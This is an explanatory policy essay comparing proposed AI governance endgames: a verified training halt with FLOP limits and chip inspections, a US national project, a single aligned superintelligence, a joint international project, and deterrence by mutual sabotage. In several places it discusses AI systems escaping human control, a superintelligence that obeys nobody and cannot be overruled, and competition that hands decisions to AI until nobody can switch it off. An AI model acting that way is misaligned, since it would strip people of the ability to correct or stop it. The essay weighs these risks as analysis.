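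The treaty limits how much computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), developers may use to train an AI system. Each FLOP is a single arithmetic step.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
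| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban starts below a level developers had already reached. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. People could keep using existing AI services, and the treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes it judged safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

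Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so the owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could not easily break the ban. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could restrict a data centre to serving users. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden clusters, and member states would offer asylum to informants.

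Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After ten years at that rate, a single H100 could reach in about five hours a level of capability that once took 10^24 FLOP. The treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Members would check compliance by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in some organisations.

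These restrictions would have to be almost perfect to keep the risk low for centuries. If they slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of its former speed, a single H100 would reach the same point after a hundred years. Progress might run out before then, but if it didn't, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure this is possible and don't think it would be morally desirable. A halt would also do little about other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics, and would deny people more advanced AI that could help prevent them.

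The most likely failure is a secret project in a powerful country. Under the draft agreement, members could request an inspection of a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, but the executive council must approve it by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on satellites, spies and informants. A government that suspected cheating might then start its own project.

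Checking what existing systems are doing is also harder than detecting the training of new ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing systems could bring superintelligence much closer just by being used. That judgement may already be out of date. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, mentions in his essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture. If existing systems could do much of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive.

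*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) objects to a voluntary moratorium on the grounds that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. It predicts that states will break any treaty that lacks verification and the threat of force. The draft agreement has both. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, a member could sabotage or bomb a forbidden project, even in a country that had never signed, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. This answers the objection in principle, but the threat would be least credible against a nuclear-armed superpower, which is also the kind of country most able to build superintelligence in secret.

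A halt leaves most options open, since people could still build superintelligence later, but they would go without its benefits in the meantime. It also gives governments central control of AI chips and a reason to watch researchers, which a would-be dictator could exploit. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence. By that argument a halt is safer than a race, but Barnett and Scher still rate its risk of harmful lock-in as medium.

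Both superpowers, and any other country on the council, would have to agree to any change to the treaty. Other members could only make recommendations. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters, and others could still attack any dangerous project it started. If each superpower still had a 1% chance per year of leaving, the halt would have only a 37% chance of lasting fifty years.

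Scher and colleagues want the halt to last only until AI development is safe. They suggest that the conditions for lifting it might include years of success in alignment research, established agreement that alignment methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. None of these conditions has a measurable threshold, so the superpowers could disagree indefinitely about whether they hold.

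The best argument for a halt is that it gives people time to learn whether they can align a superintelligence before they risk everything by building one. But a halt is incomplete as an endgame, because the lasting arrangement would be whatever came after it, which the treaty hardly describes.

### One controlling power

Barnett and Scher call the American race for a decisive advantage the US National Project. They think it may well happen, but they strongly advise against it. The US government would take control of domestic AI development, hold back other countries, and use its eventual military superiority to control AI development everywhere.

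If this worked, it would remove several dangers at once. No rival could build a misaligned system in a hurry, and terrorists would find it harder to get hold of dangerous AI. A single project could also apply the same safeguards to all its work, and a large enough lead would give it time to be careful. Barnett and Scher accept that centralisation has these advantages, but they list seven ways in which the project could fail:

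- the American lead is too small, and China overtakes it;
- dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states;
- rivals respond with sabotage or war;
- progress stalls because the project runs out of chips or good methods;
- the AI systems are misaligned, and people lose control of them;
- superintelligence brings no decisive advantage, perhaps because rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons;
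- someone uses the project to seize power, or the measures needed to secure the world prove politically unacceptable.

If the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each failure, its chance of success would be about 48%. Some failures would do little lasting harm. For example, a project that ran out of chips might leave the world much as it was. The failures also aren't independent, and preventing one can make another more likely. Moving faster to protect the lead leaves less time for alignment, while slowing down for alignment gives rivals time to catch up or attack.

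Rivals would probably know about the project. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily observe a huge computing facility in the desert, and that a pre-emptive attack could destroy it. They think it is unrealistic to expect China to wait quietly until the United States either could dictate terms or lost control of its own AI.

Barnett and Scher suggest that if the project went ahead, it might be safer to aim for one specific strategic capability than for superintelligence, because weaker systems would be less likely to escape human control. The project might avoid using force if it demonstrated its capabilities and credibly promised to share the benefits. This approach would make the first years less dangerous. But a lead in one technology rarely lasts, so the United States would have to prevent everyone else from catching up for as long as the arrangement was meant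 to last.

The government itself would be the main danger after a victory. If an authoritarian faction had a 0.5% chance per year of taking it over, the chance of a takeover within 200 years would be about 63%. With loyal AI forces and no foreign rivals, the faction might never lose power.

Other countries would lose the ability to choose their own AI policy, and probably much of their military independence. American voters might still be able to change course, but people elsewhere would depend on the goodwill of a government they hadn't elected. The project could turn back more easily before it won. Barnett and Scher hope that if its leaders recognised the danger, they would redirect the project to enforcing a global halt. Once the leaders had defeated their rivals, they would have much less reason to give up control.

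### A single aligned superintelligence

The controlling power could be an aligned superintelligence instead of a government. The winners of a race could give it the job of preventing catastrophes and the means to do it. It might detect a new pathogen or a hidden AI project long before human inspectors could, and people could check stored copies of it for drift. If its designers had aligned it correctly, no other endgame would offer such good protection for so long.

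Everything would depend on that condition, because nothing else would be strong enough to serve as a second safeguard. The designers could test weaker systems, but they could not safely test whether a superintelligence would remain loyal once it was able to overpower everyone. If there were a 10% chance that they had made a fatal mistake, the risk of catastrophe would be at least 10%, however well a correctly aligned system would perform.

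The number of options left would depend largely on whom the system obeyed. If it obeyed whoever held a certain office, a coup against one person would be enough to capture the whole world. If it obeyed nobody, its designers' mistakes might last forever. As a compromise, it could prevent a short list of catastrophes and otherwise enforce fair procedures by which people could make and change their own laws. People could amend the list, but only slowly and by a large majority. This would leave far more options open than a system that ran the world according to a full theory of the good. It would still be hard to design, since a system that prevents dictatorship must decide when a popular leader has become a dictator.

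Barak rejects the whole approach. He thinks a future in which AI or a few unelected people control humanity is bad even if everyone is well off. He would not trust AI systems with the independence they would need to stop a power grab, and thinks it would be undemocratic to let their makers grant it. He also argues that an AI system working in a classified facility knows too little about the outside world to tell whether its orders are part of a coup. This last point applies less to a superintelligence that watched the whole world, but the others apply more, because people who disagreed with it could not overrule it.

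### A joint international project

Several governments could instead build advanced AI together in one institution. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this "CERN for AI" to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. They note that policymakers have shown less interest in a CERN for AI than in an American project.

The members of an international project would have no reason to race against one another. They could keep the most dangerous systems in a few guarded places but require several governments to approve any important use. This requirement would protect against a coup in one country. That protection is the best argument for an international project, and neither a national project nor a balance of powers can offer it.

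The project might follow a halt, as Barnett and Scher suggest, while a moratorium still binds everyone else. If it started without a halt, it would have to stay ahead of outsiders, and its members would be under some of the same pressure to hurry as a national project.

Governments would also have to agree on who could join, how members would vote and what the project could build. They might do this at a convention held when AI begins to speed up technological progress dramatically. The United States could promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month once a panel of experts, using technical and economic indicators, declared that this point had come. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal American models. The delegates could discuss AI, new weapons, claims on resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and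 how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

This timing would make the danger easier for political leaders to take seriously than it is years in advance, and delegates could use AI to help them deliberate. No country would yet be powerful enough to ignore the others. But if superintelligence arrived within weeks, the convention would probably be too late, and if the leading country were only a few weeks ahead, it might refuse to pause. A month is also very little time to write rules meant to last centuries. Delegates would do better to adopt temporary rules and extend the pause than to settle questions such as who owns star systems.

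Choosing the members is difficult too. A coalition of democracies would find it easier to agree on values and share secrets than a group that included China. But China might see such a coalition as much like an American bid for control, and could respond with the same sabotage or threats of war. A project that included both superpowers would be less provocative but much harder to negotiate.

Cooperation would not solve the alignment problem. Barnett and Scher argue that governments cannot currently write an agreement that allows broad progress in AI but forbids misaligned systems, because researchers cannot reliably tell which systems are misaligned. A joint project could spend more time on alignment than competing projects could. But its scientists might still be wrong, and if every government relied on them, there might be nobody outside the project able to notice.

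The most serious long-term danger is that the host government ignores the voting rules and sends in its army. If the chance of a successful seizure were 1 in 1,000 per year, the chance over a thousand years would be about 63%. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times the ten-century threshold's limit for all causes combined.

Technical safeguards could make a seizure less useful. Discussing countries that leave the halt, Scher and colleagues describe hardware locks that would stop chips from working unless several parties regularly renewed their approval, and switches that would let one country permanently disable another's clusters. The same devices could protect a joint project, although a host might learn to remove the locks or copy the models to other chips. Members could also misuse the locks. If every member had to approve each renewal, any of them could threaten to shut the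 project down, and if a majority were enough, the majority could cut off the rest.

The project would prevent anyone outside it from developing advanced AI, and its members might come to use their monopoly to gain income and influence over everyone else. The members could later change course under whatever voting rule they had adopted. This gives more groups a say than a national project would, but citizens could take part only through their governments, and countries outside the project perhaps not at all. How well the project preserved options would therefore depend heavily on its membership and voting rules, and rival governments would have the most reason to disagree about those.

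### Many powers in balance

Hendrycks and colleagues would maintain the balance through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which they model on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to build a superintelligence that would give it control over everyone, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if necessary, go on to bomb data centres. Because states would expect this response, none would try to build such a system.

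They think the AI superpowers are already in this situation, because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. The powers would also share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, so they would track advanced chips and guard the most capable models against theft. Each state could still use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces.

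The best argument for deterrence is that it needs little trust. A government doesn't have to believe its rival's promises if it can see what the rival is building and stop it. But Barnett and Scher point out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and weak enough for foreign governments to spy on and sabotage the projects. The victim might also learn from each attack how to prevent the next, until no method of sabotage worked. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of ballistic attack, which would make it dangerously unstable.

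Rivals might also act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems conduct AI research without human help. If this made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. If rivals then needed six months to discover such a project, agree on what it meant and decide to attack it, the project would have made five years' worth of progress in the meantime.

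Even a workable balance would probably be too dangerous to last for centuries. If suspicion about AI caused one serious crisis every ten years, and each had a 1% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, the risk would be nearly 10% per century. Better communication between governments could make crises rarer and less dangerous, but it would have to cut that risk about a hundredfold to meet the ten-century threshold.

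Deterrence also targets deliberate attempts to dominate, but superintelligence could arrive without such an attempt. Barnett and Scher argue that even if the United States and China credibly renounced seeking a decisive advantage over each other, both might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. One mistake would then be enough to endanger everyone. They rate the risk of losing control of AI under this arrangement as medium and the risk of war as high.

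Sabotage and a verified halt are more similar than they seem. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could make deterrence stable by letting one another monitor their AI projects and by dismantling some of their data centres and chip factories. If countries did both, the result would look much like a global halt. And the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues relies on the threat of military force. The main difference is that a treaty sets out in advance what is forbidden, whereas under deterrence each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

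**Power within countries.** Even when power is balanced between states, a few people in each state can control all the advanced AI. Barak is more concerned with this concentration within countries. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to keep their lead over China, so he isn't arguing for a balance between states. But he wants ordinary people in free countries to have access to the best systems. He accepts restrictions that address specific, measurable risks but opposes broad ones based on hypothetical dangers.

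One of Barak's reasons is that a government staffed by AI systems would lose the check that disobedient officials provide. His remedy is to give legislatures, courts, journalists and citizens strong AI systems of their own, so that they can keep up with the executive. A monitoring system could search far more documents than a human investigator. Its operators could also give it access to more secrets, because they could erase its memory afterwards.

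Barak also thinks secrecy could make war more likely. In one of his scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack that falls well short of a catastrophe, and a frightened US government withdraws new models from the public, so that only AI companies and the security services can use the best systems. China starts a secret programme of its own, rumours spread about what each side has, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. This is one illustration among many, not a forecast, but it shows how a restriction meant to prevent misuse could increase the risk of war.

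Wide access is safest where defence is easier than attack. Barak expects defence to be easier in computer security, because AI could help even a small hospital find and repair flaws in its systems. He is less sure about biological weapons. He sees restrictions on what models will answer about them mainly as a way to gain time, which societies should use to detect outbreaks earlier, produce vaccines faster and screen orders for DNA.

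Scher and colleagues argue that this general strategy could fail even if defence would eventually win, because attackers could use a new capability before everyone had repaired their systems. They also think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. Barnett and Scher raise a related objection to their Light-Touch scenario, in which private companies continue to develop AI with little government involvement. They argue that dangerous systems would eventually reach people whom no threat of retaliation could deter, such as suicidal terrorists. They add that having many AI developers might not spread power very evenly, because a few people could still become immensely rich or use AI to extort the rest.

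This is the strongest case against wide access as a permanent arrangement. Barak acknowledges that restrictions on biological information will not hold forever, so his approach can provide existential security only if lasting defences are ready before the restrictions fail. His argument is more convincing as advice for the years before an endgame, because citizens who already have the means to investigate their government are more likely to notice, and perhaps prevent, an attempt to make its power permanent.

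In a world of many powers, competition could remove options that none of them had decided to give up, even if many powers still existed. Such a world appears to leave the most options open because no single group can impose its values everywhere, but nobody could change its overall direction, even though each power could change its own policy. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition might lead companies and armies to hand over one decision after another to AI, because those that refused would fall behind. Eventually the economy would depend so heavily on these systems that nobody could switch them off without serious harm. The same pressure could drive a rush to claim resources in space.

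### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Two calls in 2026 for a slower pace are more modest than any of these arrangements. One is *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI industry employees, and the other is a request by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for an extra year or two. Both would gain time if heeded, but neither describes who should control advanced AI afterwards.

How much that time helps depends on how quickly safety research advances. If the first superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, two more years would lower that to about 16% if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, or to 5% if research halves it each year. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, but think it might still not be enough.

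A slowdown also depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, other countries would probably catch up in a couple of years. Barak warns that if companies stopped training new models but kept selling existing ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. He also thinks a pause could protect today's leading companies from newcomers.

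The extra time would be most useful if governments worked on things that several endgames require. They could find out where the world's AI chips are, test inspection methods and give oversight bodies the technical staff they lack, without committing anyone to a permanent arrangement. A halt or a joint project would need all of this, and much of it would make deterrence more stable.

### How the four compare

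The ratings in the following table are original to this comparison. The existential security ratings cover ten centuries and allow for the chance that an arrangement fails at the start or has a hidden flaw. They assume that each endgame stays in place, so the rating for a halt excludes the benefits of a safer arrangement that might follow it. The endgame with one controlling power has two rows because a government and a superintelligence would fail in different ways.

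| Endgame | Most likely failure | Main options closed | Who could change course | Existential security | Optionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified halt | A secret project, or a superpower leaves | Benefits of more advanced AI, while the halt lasts | The United States and China, if both agree | Fair for decades, poor for centuries | High, but two governments hold most of the power |
| One controlling state | War or misalignment during the race, or a later dictatorship | Independence of all other countries | Whoever controls that state | Poor, because of the race and the danger of a takeover | Low |
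| One aligned superintelligence | It is not aligned after all | Anything its instructions forbid | Those it obeys, or nobody | Excellent if aligned, otherwise none | Low, or moderate if people can amend its instructions |
| Joint international project | No agreement, misalignment, or seizure by a member | Independent development of advanced AI | Member governments, by their voting rule | Fair, if alignment succeeds and no member can seize control | Moderate to high, depending on membership and voting rules |
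| Many powers in balance | War, an accident in one country, or an attack by terrorists | Few at first, more as competition continues | Each power for itself, nobody for the whole | Poor | High at first, then probably falling |
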